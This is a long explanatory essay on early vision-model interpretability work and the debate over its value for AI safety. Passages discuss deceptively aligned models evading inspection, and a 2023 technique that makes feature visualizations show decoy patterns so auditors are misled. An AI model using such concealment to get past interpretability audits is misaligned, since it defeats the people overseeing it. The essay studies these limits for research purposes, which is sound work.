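Olah had a reason to expect his methods to keep working as models improved. According to evhub, he thought that very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and still better ones become clearer. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, Krizhevsky's weaker network from 2012. Olah guessed that this trend would continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. When Ofer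 asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would fall in this progression, Olah speculated that it had abstractions no human player had, and hoped that people could learn them with effort.

Filan did not find the evidence strong. He wrote in his review that better classifiers might seem to have more human concepts, but that it is hard to be confident about those concepts without knowing how a network constructs them. The trend also concerns concepts and provides little evidence about goals. A model might represent "dog", "door" and "supervisor" clearly while researchers still could not predict what it would do about any of them.

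### Pace's argument about security

Pace admired the research and expected it to greatly improve both people's understanding of machine learning and the usefulness of the systems. But he doubted that each gain in transparency would make a system more secure, and thought that securing it might take much more work.

The reasoning is familiar from computer security, where an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a system has n flaws, any one of which is enough for a disaster, and its auditors have a probability p of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, then

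chance that no flaw remains = pⁿ

Auditors who find half of 20 flaws on average have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding them all. If they find 90% on average, the chance is still only 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Researchers therefore gain nearly all the security at the end, after many years of what looks like excellent progress.

This arithmetic applies when something will find and exploit any remaining flaw. If the flaws only cause accidents, removing half of them may prevent about half of the accidents, so partial transparency is well worth having. Olah's case for auditing assumes that flaws only cause accidents. That is reasonable for a classifier that confuses woks with noodles, but much less reasonable for a capable system with its own goals, which is the case that first interested many people in alignment.

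Pace also said he didn't understand the Clarity team's picture of the risk well. He couldn't tell whether the team expected AI to go badly by default, where it thought the biggest dangers came from, or what technical work it thought would prevent them. He asked for a crisp claim about how optimization gets into a system and which features of a transparent system would let people find and remove it with reasonable effort. He called himself a layman on the details of machine learning and admitted that this was a hard request.

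Nobody replied to that comment. Olah preferred studying real networks to theorising about how AI would fail, so he may have had no such picture to give. His approach is a coherent way to do science, but it gave other people no way to tell which discoveries about InceptionV1, if any, were progress on safety.

### Charbel-Raphaël's critique

By 2023 far more people were doing interpretability, mostly on language models, and Charbel-Raphaël thought they had adopted the field's earlier justifications without checking them. He had once given a talk on the risks of AI followed by one on interpretability, and an audience member asked what the point of the second was. He wrote that an image from *Feature Visualization* was pretty and asked whether it was useful. He conceded that this was a feeling, not an argument. He also said that he had deliberately erred towards making his claims too strong,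 and that his target was research on GPT-like models. Most of the post is therefore only indirectly relevant to the vision work, as a test of the reasons people gave for it.

His broadest claim was that people can probably achieve any goal of interpretability better by other means. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he expected that it would have done so mainly by prompting the model and reading the answers. He also thought that interpretability usually explained phenomena after other people had discovered them. His example was grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples later starts to get new ones right. Researchers observed this before they looked inside the network to explain it.

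Charbel-Raphaël used Hubinger's own work to argue about deception. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and Charbel-Raphaël estimated that the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, but might still do it if the chance came.

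*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* most harshly criticises what it calls enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. If the visualization for one feature looks like a gun, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise guns. Charbel-Raphaël compared this approach to judging a substance by its individual atoms. The properties that matter, such as an ability to hack or to flatter, come from many features working together, and sometimes from the model's interaction with things outside it.

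He noted that researchers had already tried something like this on vision models. Several projects had labelled neurons automatically, and in his view they had not changed how anyone made vision systems more robust or less risky. This part of the critique bears most directly on image classifiers, and it is a fair complaint about usefulness. But the labelling projects were not the Clarity team's, and they attached short descriptions to neurons, whereas the team spent its time on how neurons combine. The projects are therefore a weak test of whether it helps to know how a model works.

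He also thought interpretability might do harm by giving people a false sense of control, making companies look more careful than they were, or speeding up capabilities.

Richard Ngo, another contributor to the forum, strongly disagreed. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. In his opinion, alignment researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little following up whatever gave them useful feedback. Charbel-Raphaël had anticipated the comparison with astronomy and thought it too general, with some justification, since the same argument would support research on almost anything. Ngo also argued, more specifically, that interpretability is the most promising route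 to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that people need such an understanding to build systems that are safe by design.

Shah, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, gave a more practical defence. He saw interpretability as a bet on letting people do new things with a model, which other safety techniques could then use. For example, a tool might identify a consideration that a model's answer depends on, so that testers could build a case where that consideration changes but the right answer doesn't. He also favoured practical tasks because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them. He pointed out that two of the objections, that the work could help capabilities and that models might learn to fool the tools, applied to any method of building aligned models. If those objections were decisive, he suggested, the post should have opposed almost every theory of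 impact for alignment.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the critique. He thought that mechanistic interpretability had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and that it was a long way from doing so. As an example from the vision work, he estimated that the research on neurons that detect curves had explained about 50% of the loss, the measure of a network's error. The first half of a network's performance is by far the easiest to get, and a much smaller network could match it. He estimated that the research had explained "probably well less than 10%" of what training had really achieved. Abram Demski drew a different conclusion, writing that if existing work was unimpressive, people could do better work.

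Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and softened it. He thought it had been a little too strong to call auditing deception "out of reach", and that he had probably been wrong about the danger of interpretability advancing capabilities. He also wrote that he had been dismissing the value of understanding how models work. He still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat more classical methods at a goal outside interpretability on a non-toy task. The concession about understanding matters most for the vision work, because understanding was most of what that work offered.

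### The case for starting with vision

In the mid-2010s, image classifiers were among the most capable networks whose internals anyone could study. InceptionV1 won the classification task in the main image-recognition contest of 2014. This is a weaker defence of later work. By March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared, the network was almost six years old and OpenAI had released GPT-2. Ease of interpretation also influenced the choice. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used the network because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Starting with the easiest case is normal in a new science, but success there is weaker evidence about harder cases.

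Image classifiers can also learn a proxy for what they are meant to recognise. If woks and noodles always appear together in the training pictures, a network scores equally well by detecting either, so training doesn't favour the one people meant. The network that OpenAI and Google studied had learned to treat noodles as evidence for a wok. An agent could learn a proxy for its designers' goal in the same way. But a classifier that relies on noodles gives a wrong label, while an agent with the wrong goal might pursue it skilfully and resist correction. The vision work therefore gives real examples of networks learning the wrong thing, but doesn't show what a capable system would do as a result.

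The argument from basic science came up when Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* to alignment researchers. One reader worried that people could become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something important, such as a mesa-optimizer. Another replied that the article was about a scientific question and did not address mesa-optimization directly. This reader thought it was relevant to safety only if understanding a network is a prerequisite for the applications, and that it would be a mistake to expect each research problem to connect directly to a particular danger.

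The same reply did suggest that researchers could check their understanding by discarding the 5% of the network they did not understand, along with any optimizer hidden there, and rewriting the rest as ordinary code. If the rewritten program performed much worse than the original, they had understood the network less well than they thought. Goh had described a similar standard in a comment on evhub's post a few months earlier, saying that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. Greenblatt's estimate for the curve detectors shows how hard this standard is to meet.

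Others in the discussion of *Zoom In* disagreed about how anything important could end up in the obscure 5%. One thought this would happen only if a model was actively hiding something, and that trainers could use their tools to steer it away from deception before it learned to hide. Someone else replied that ordinary networks already rely on patterns people can't see, so an important calculation might be obscure by accident. Image classifiers are good evidence on this question because they have no reason to hide anything. If a large part of InceptionV1 can't be explained, then an obscure region in a more advanced model is no sign of bad intent, and auditors can't use obscurity as a warning.

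There was also an argument that the findings would generalise. Some calculations probably have no readable structure, such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to scramble its input. But a network trained on real-world data has to deal with things like trees and cars, which recur in recognisable forms, and it may well pick up that structure whatever its architecture. If so, what researchers learned about features in photographs at least partly applies to features in general. The language-model research on the Transformer Circuits Thread began from this hope.

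The disagreement about usefulness continued after the vision work ended. A Stanford page, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the view that analysis is overrated because AI is a branch of engineering, and concrete results guide engineers better than something as nebulous as understanding. It grants that some caution about over-investing may be reasonable. Others now want interpretability researchers to measure themselves by their results on safety-relevant tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such work takes all the extra effort of looking inside a model and then has to compete with methods that don't, so only the methods that win the comparison survive, whether or not anyone has understood anything.

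### Whether early safety research ignored machine learning

By 2020 Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in a real image classifier, and the team's leader had a safety argument for doing so. Their work is a counterexample to the common criticism that early AI safety research theorised about imaginary systems and neglected the machine learning of its day.

It is a small one, however. The Clarity team had only five members in June 2020, and alignment researchers had heard very little about Olah's reasons before November 2019. Even then Pace, whose job was to read the forum, couldn't say what the team thought the danger was. A year later Filan nominated evhub's post for the forum's annual review because he thought the safety community there still underrated this way of thinking. So the criticism is roughly right about what people discussed in alignment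 circles, but it is wrong if it means that nobody concerned about advanced AI was doing experiments.

Within a few years the complaint had reversed. Charbel-Raphaël reported that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of a June 2023 training programme for new safety researchers were on interpretability. He thought this was far too many, and Ngo, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else, said he was probably right.

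## How far the inside of an image classifier could be understood

Whether interpretability deserved so many newcomers depended partly on how well the early work had met its own goals. According to evhub, Olah thought of interpretability as something like reverse compilation, which would turn a trained network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Most other researchers tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases, whereas Olah was prepared to inspect every neuron.

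### What would count as success

In a comment on evhub's post, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. He didn't see how code like the Linux kernel, which works in discrete steps, could behave identically to a neural network, which calculates with continuous quantities. He also wasn't sure how it would work if the code only had to capture the important elements of the network.

Goh replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Perfect agreement is nearly impossible, if only because computers round numbers. As a working definition, he proposed a readable network that could replace the original without changing the final accuracy. Under this definition, researchers could round the weights and delete any that made no difference, but they could not substitute a simplified approximation, which Goh said the team had no interest in making. He accepted that the result would be numerical code, but thought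 people could understand that too. His example was SIFT, a hand-designed algorithm for finding distinctive points in a picture.

Goh's test is demanding, but a readable version of a classifier could pass it and still behave differently from the original. Two classifiers can each label 70 of 100 pictures correctly and make different mistakes on the other 30. The readable version could also leave out a rule that rarely applies, such as the auditing game's rule for labelling a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and still match the original's accuracy. An auditor would also need the two versions to agree on individual pictures, including unusual ones.

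### Making a picture of what a neuron detects

To read a network, researchers have to find out what its neurons respond to. They could look through photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most, but a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting snouts, fur or the grass behind them. Feature visualization avoids this problem by generating an image from scratch. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the aim is to find the x that makes a(x) as large as possible. The usual method is gradient ascent:

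1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change that activation.
4. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat until the activation is high enough or stops rising.

The fourth step is

new x = x + η × (change in a ÷ change in x)

where η sets the size of the step. If making a pixel one unit brighter would raise the activation by 0.3, and η is 0.1, the pixel becomes 0.03 units brighter.

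Without further constraints, the result is usually a mess of fine, repetitive patterns that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. Almost any combination of pixels is possible, and photographs are a tiny fraction of them. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a term or procedure that favours more natural images. One version subtracts a penalty for roughness, meaning large differences between neighbouring pixels:

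score = a(x) − λ × roughness

Suppose a noisy pattern has an activation of 12 and a roughness of 50, while a smooth drawing of a curve has an activation of 10 and a roughness of 5. Gradient ascent on the activation alone favours the noise. If λ times the roughness is subtracted from the activation, with λ = 0.1, the curve scores higher, at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 against 12 − 5 = 7 for the noise.

*Note on Feature Visualization* describes two other approaches. One changes how the computer represents the picture, for instance as a sum of waves or as the output of an image-generating network, which makes some kinds of image easier to produce than others. The other moves the picture slightly or adds noise during the process, so that a pattern remains only if it still activates the neuron after these changes.

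Regularizers make it harder to tell what the finished picture shows about a neuron. In his review of evhub's post, Filan pointed out that these methods produce bizarre images when the search space is wide enough, which suggested to him that researchers did not understand what the neurons represented. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues emphasised that everything in a visualization is there because it made the neuron fire more, which establishes a causal link that photographs alone cannot. That is true of the pictures the regularizer allows, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to such pictures, so they also checked its behaviour on real images.

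### Activation atlases

Neurons rarely work alone, and a network with hundreds of them in a layer can combine them in far too many ways for anyone to visualize. Carter and the other creators of activation atlases compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than the words people make from them. They built an atlas by collecting the combinations that occur when InceptionV1 processes ordinary photographs:

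1. Run one million randomly chosen training images through the network, and record every neuron's activation in one layer at one random position in each image. If the layer has 512 neurons, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to plot each list as a point on a flat page, with similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the page and average all the lists in each cell.
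4. Use feature visualization to generate an image for each average.
5. Estimate which labels each average supports by calculating its attribution to all 1,000 classes.

In the fourth step, the target is a whole list of activations, v, rather than one neuron. If h is the list that the current image produces, the simplest objective is to make h·v large, where h·v means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An image can score well on this by activating a few neurons very strongly and ignoring the rest. The atlas therefore used

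score = (h·v) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)ⁿ

The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and smaller when they don't. If the target is (3, 4), an image with activations (20, 0) has h·v = 60, while an image with activations (6, 8) has h·v = 50. The cosine is 0.6 for the first image and 1 for the second, so with n = 1 the scores become 36 and 50, and the image with the same proportions as the target scores higher.

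The atlas of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, water, plants, buildings, text and food. Concepts become more specific in later layers. Carter described a vague "mammalian" area in one layer that separates into animals and people in the next. In a middle layer, sand and water are separate concepts that both support the label "sandbar". Near the output, they have merged into one. For "fireboat", a middle layer combines detectors for windows, cranes and water. Windows alone support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the crane and water detectors to distinguish the two.

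These are descriptions of what people see in generated pictures, and the method involves choices that affect those pictures. Carter and co-authors acknowledged that the map depends heavily on the settings of the program that flattens it, that a badly chosen grid can hide important features by averaging them, and that an atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sample. They also tried grouping the lists with standard clustering methods, but preferred their own method partly because its images looked better and were easier to interpret. That is a reasonable criterion for a map people will explore, but it means that the map's clarity isn't independent evidence that the network is easy to interpret.

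### Predicting mistakes with patches

The atlases passed a better test when their makers used them to predict the network's errors. The researchers compared the features that supported two similar labels, looked for one that did not belong, and pasted a small picture of it into a photograph. The map for "great white shark" contained something like a baseball, apparently because one detector responded to both red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". When they made the baseball bigger, the label became "baseball". Similarly, the network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives.

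Carter and co-authors checked whether these successes were isolated by trying ten patches for each pair of labels on 1,000 training images. They compared the results with those from patches of random noise, in case a patch worked just by hiding part of the image. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five images, and in about half when they used the most effective size and whichever of the four corners worked best.

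OpenAI's announcement gives different figures, reporting that noodles in the corner of a picture of a frying pan fool the network 45% of the time and that some other attacks succeed up to 93% of the time. Neither publication explains how these numbers relate to the article's two in five. Most likely, the article's figure is an average over many patches, while OpenAI's are for individual ones. An average of 40% can include one patch that works 93% of the time and several that rarely work.

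People need some understanding of the network to make such predictions, and theirs were right about half the time, too often to be luck. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a classifier, work much more reliably, and Carter and co-authors recommended a different method to anyone who just wanted as many patches as possible. The atlas was useful because it revealed mistakes that nobody had been looking for. However, Carter and co-authors tested only one network, and many comparisons between labels revealed nothing to exploit.

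"Activation Atlas" describes its method as inadequate for improving models, because atlases of two slightly different networks could not be compared. An atlas also showed which combinations of neurons occur, but not how the network calculates them. The Circuits articles took up that problem a year later.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

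1. Features are the basic units of a network, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and modeled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. The paper argued that it was still worth stating a strong version of an idea so that others could test it.

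The first claim was controversial. Some researchers took it for granted that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others had evidence that image classifiers rely mostly on texture or on patterns that people can't perceive, and suspected that a supposed "dog detector" was detecting something that merely accompanied dogs. A feature in *Zoom In* can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of several neurons in a layer:

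feature = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

where the a's are the neurons' activations. This definition matters because a network could have perfectly clear features without having neurons that correspond to them one by one.

"Zoom In" acknowledged that its evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features, was weak and "anecdotal". It reported curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, including AlexNet and some trained on pictures of places instead of objects. If the claim were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it were mostly false, they might have to start again with each new model.

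*Zoom In* also described a feature that nobody on the team had expected. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They puzzled the researchers until they realised that this pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Finding these detectors is better evidence that people can learn from a network than finding curve detectors, which anyone might have predicted.

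### Ten curve detectors

The Clarity team examined one family of features much more thoroughly than any other. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves, each at a different angle. They thought curves were a good place to settle the argument about meaningful features because researchers generally agreed that networks detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complicated. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make as many test images as they liked.

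Feature visualization of the curve-detecting neurons produced curves every time, even when the researchers set it to generate varied images. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle became active. Drawings of curves could produce activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset, and changing the drawings' colour or brightness had little effect.

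To test one of the neurons without relying on generated images, Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, not knowing how strongly each one activated it. He sorted them into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle and images with no relevant curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But the neuron was active for only 11% of patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly did not look like curves to him.

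To work out how much the weak activations mattered, the researchers multiplied each activation by its probability. Suppose that a neuron outputs 10 for 50 of every 1,000 patches and 500 for two of them:

weak activations: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

strong activations: 0.002 × 500 = 1

In the hypothetical neuron, the two strong cases contribute twice as much to the average output as the 50 weak ones. In the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

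*Curve Detectors* attributes the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy images. When Cammarata saw no curve, a visualization of what had activated the neuron often revealed a faint one, and the article concludes that the neuron might be better than a person at detecting curves. Some of these faint curves are probably real, since he was getting afterimages from staring at so many curves. But if researchers assume a label is wrong whenever it conflicts with the neuron's response, they can't use the labels to show that their account of the neuron is wrong. The case for curve detectors is convincing because several methods agree, but it is less convincing on this point.

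The same experiments showed that the neurons were fragile. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved their activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore an accurate name for what these neurons usually do, but one could not use it to predict their response to an image designed to mislead them.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The researchers then looked at how the network builds these detectors from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an earlier detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence from short pieces of curve that line up. When they respond most strongly to opposite angles, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues could thus read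 a method for detecting curves directly from the weights.

Olah tested this account by writing a short Python program that set the weights of a replacement network without copying the old ones. The new network had hundreds of neurons in five layers, which built up from simple edge detectors through lines and small curves to full curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its artificial neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as those in the original network, across a range of sizes and angles.

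Rohin Shah called this a powerful validation in his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of alignment research. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, far too many to memorise, but the same pattern recurs at different angles. Shah estimated that this repetition reduces what people have to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters. He wondered whether networks trained on language would have similar symmetries.

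Shah also noted that the artificial circuit, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. A classifier needs to find curves of many colours and textures in photographs, so the artificial circuit reproduced the core of the method but lacked much of what made it useful. The team's best result was an interpretable approximation, which Goh had said the team did not want.

The team did understand some circuits well enough to predict the effect of changing them. InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads facing left and right along separate paths, which inhibit each other before the network combines them. In simplified form:

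left = max(0, L − R)

right = max(0, R − L)

dog's head = max(0, left + right)

where L and R are the evidence for each direction. With L = 1 and R = 0, or the reverse, the last neuron outputs 1. With L = R = 1, it outputs 0. If this account is correct, deleting the right-facing path should harm only one group of pictures. Olah reported in 2020 that when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

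### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and feature visualization shows whiskers, fur and shiny metal separately rather than a subtle feature they share. Olah and colleagues considered such neurons a major obstacle to understanding circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

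They traced one example to its source. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, and thought it let the network store more features than it has neurons. Two dog neurons are enough to show how it could work. Suppose that each outputs 1 for a different breed, and that a car makes both output 0.7. A later neuron can recover the car:

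car = max(0, first dog neuron + second dog neuron − 1)

Either breed alone gives 0, and a car gives 0.4. But both breeds together give 1, a false positive stronger than the response to a real car. The network can save neurons this way as long as such combinations are rare.

Superposition undermines the plan of inspecting every neuron, because some features have no neuron of their own. *Curve Detectors* reported gaps in the range of angles that its ten neurons covered, and partly explained them by neurons that respond to curves at two angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It revealed more curve detectors, which filled earlier gaps, and it split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

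Gorton's results support the claim that features are directions, and suggest that some of the confusion came from looking at neurons one at a time. They also show that researchers had missed some of the curve detectors, the best-understood family in the network, despite months of careful work. An auditor who had checked every neuron could have missed a feature more important than a curve in the same way.

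### How much of the network anyone understood

In June 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Those layers have about 1,000 neurons, so the team understood only about a quarter of the rest, which include the detectors for whole objects. He wrote that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field. The network was still far from being as readable as code, but the team understood much more of it than most researchers would have expected a few years before.

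Filan did not expect this approach to scale, because it involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand. The curve research gives him some support. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. If every group of ten neurons took three months, one team would need 250 years to study all 10,000. *Curve Detectors* replies that people can usually see a family's main function at a glance, and that the researchers understood the basics of curves almost immediately. But they would not have found the fragility or the missing angles that way. Quick labels may be enough to map the network, but building a replacement that preserves its accuracy requires the slower study.

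Automatic methods can reduce the work. Andrade (2025) pruned a vision network, removing connections to isolate the circuit for each category of object. With about half of the connections removed, the circuits kept 90.9% of the original network's score on average when tested on new images. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that, on a similar measure, a median of 5% of the connections was enough for 85% of the original score.

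Pruning narrows down where researchers need to look, but they still have to work out what the remaining neurons do. The scores are also hard to interpret as measures of faithfulness. In *Dissecting sparse circuits*, they often rose as connections were removed, reaching a median peak of 188% of the original with about 13% of the connections left. The paper suggests this happens because the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing categories. A circuit without that inhibition may be better at its own category, but it no longer does what it did inside the network, which would count as a failure under Goh's definition.

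### Whether the pictures help people understand

Researchers who looked at feature visualizations all day might have learned to read them in a way that other people could not, or convinced themselves that they had. In 2021 Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing people either synthetic images from feature visualization or the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, then asking which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly about 82% of the time with the synthetic images and about 92% with the photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

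The synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than photographs. This is awkward for feature visualization, which the Clarity team used to name neurons, but it doesn't make the technique useless. The task was to predict which photographs activate a unit, which gave photographs an advantage. If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show clocks, people will correctly pick another clock even if the unit only detects curves. Feature visualization is meant to expose that kind of mistake, but the experiment did not measure whether it did.

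A more serious problem is that a network's owner can make the pictures lie. In 2023 researchers built networks whose feature visualizations showed patterns of their choice, although the networks still handled photographs normally. The trick exploits the fact that generated images look so unlike photographs that a network can tell them apart:

output = normal response, if the image looks like a photograph

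output = response to the decoy, if it looks generated

Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it only triggers the second response. The researchers also found that even an ordinary network processes generated images along rather different paths from natural ones. The conclusions of the curve research still hold, because nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 and the research did not rely on visualizations alone. But an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment can't rely on these visualizations.

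### A game-playing agent and a larger vision model

By 2020 the group was also applying its methods to a game-playing agent. Olah had noticed that networks trained to play Atari games seemed to have few meaningful features, unlike image classifiers. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a Distill article published that November, Jacob Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. They identified features for objects such as enemies, traps and coins, and traced how these affected the agent's choices and its estimate of how well it was doing. When they altered the weights so that the agent no longer detected one type of hazard, it failed more often because of that hazard.

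"Understanding RL Vision" proposed that interpretable features form when the training data is varied enough. The game CoinRun generates new levels automatically, and agents trained on more levels had features that were easier to interpret. This would explain why features were harder to interpret in agents trained on Atari games. Those games show much the same scenes again and again, so an agent can do well by learning details of particular screens.

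Of the vision work, the CoinRun study came closest to the systems that alignment researchers worried about, though it mostly explained what the agent could detect. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that only pursued moving right would behave identically in training. Both might have a coin detector, so finding one would not show which goal the agent had.

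The other extension was to CLIP, OpenAI's much larger model of pictures and captions. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a 2021 study by Goh and others found multimodal neurons, which respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Others respond to particular people, emotions or regions. Some had learned stereotypes. For example, a neuron for terrorism responds to the Middle East.

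Studying these neurons also gave the researchers a way to change CLIP's answers. CLIP correctly labelled an apple as a Granny Smith, but when the researchers stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" on it to the apple, CLIP labelled it an "iPod" with near certainty. Shah cautioned that CLIP had to complete a caption with a single label, so it might have represented both the apple and the paper and still answered "iPod". Gwern later pointed him to demonstrations in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the problem. Even after finding the neuron for written words, a researcher would need to know how the model weighs the writing against the fruit to say what the model had got wrong.

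The researchers could not explain how CLIP can often tell that a picture was taken in San Francisco. They found no neuron for the city and no obvious calculation such as "California" plus "city". Stanislav Fort, in a blog post that Shah also summarised, found that handwritten labels raised CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs from 87.37% to 100%. Changes to the pixels too slight for people to notice could then reverse the effect, and a new label could reverse it again. Fort ran further experiments but found no clear explanation.

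### The predicted curve

Olah had predicted that networks would become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, after an awkward stage in which they lacked the capacity for clear concepts. CLIP gives this some support, because its neuron that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing represents a more human concept than anything in InceptionV1. But it is easy to find impressive neurons by searching a large model, and the San Francisco example shows that a model can have an ability without an obvious neuron for it. To test the prediction, researchers need to compare many neurons from many models without picking the best ones.

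In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested how easily people could interpret neurons sampled from nine vision models. They used a task like the one in Borowski's experiment and collected well over 100,000 answers from human participants. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the neurons easier to interpret. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and some did worse.

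This is evidence against the prediction as Olah drew it, because the newer models classified images much more accurately and should have been further along the upward part of the curve. It also suggests that the team's success with InceptionV1 came partly from choosing an unusually readable network. However, the experiment measured how well people could predict what activates individual units, not whether they could follow the calculations that connect them. If newer models store more of their concepts in superposition, their neurons could become harder to read while the concepts themselves became clearer. Olah's curve might then still hold for features, but researchers would first have to find the features, which they could no longer do just by looking at one neuron after another.

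## Whether the methods carried over to language models and safety audits

By 2019 Olah had often heard that his methods would fail on models that were much larger, worked with language, used reinforcement learning or made plans. He and Amodei began to test this on language models at Anthropic, after leaving OpenAI. In 2021, Amodei recalls, the team developed some of the mathematics and software it needed and immediately found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. It also found single neurons that represented particular words or concepts, as in the vision models, but the vast majority of neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

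### What carried over and what researchers had to add

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

list after a layer = list before the layer + the layer's output

Some layers also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, a step with no counterpart in InceptionV1. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

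*Zoom In* had defined a feature as a direction, which may involve many neurons. This definition and the idea of superposition both proved essential for language models. The Clarity team had found a car feature spread across neurons for dogs. In language models, features normally share neurons in this way, and Amodei writes that this blocked progress for a while. Researchers overcame the problem with sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that Gorton used in 2024 to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. The features they found in language models could be subtle. One responded to hesitation, whether literal or figurative, and another to genres of music that express discontent.

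The methods worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model far larger than InceptionV1, but left a larger share of it unexplained. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in the model and used another AI system to describe them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. In that case 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total, whereas Olah thought in 2020 that his team understood about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons. The comparison is rough, because features aren't neurons and an automatic description is a much lower standard than Olah's.

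Circuits carried over in a more limited form. Researchers now draw attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one another and to the answer on one prompt. In one of Amodei's examples, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". The Clarity team had read its curve circuits from the weights, so its account applied to every picture, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

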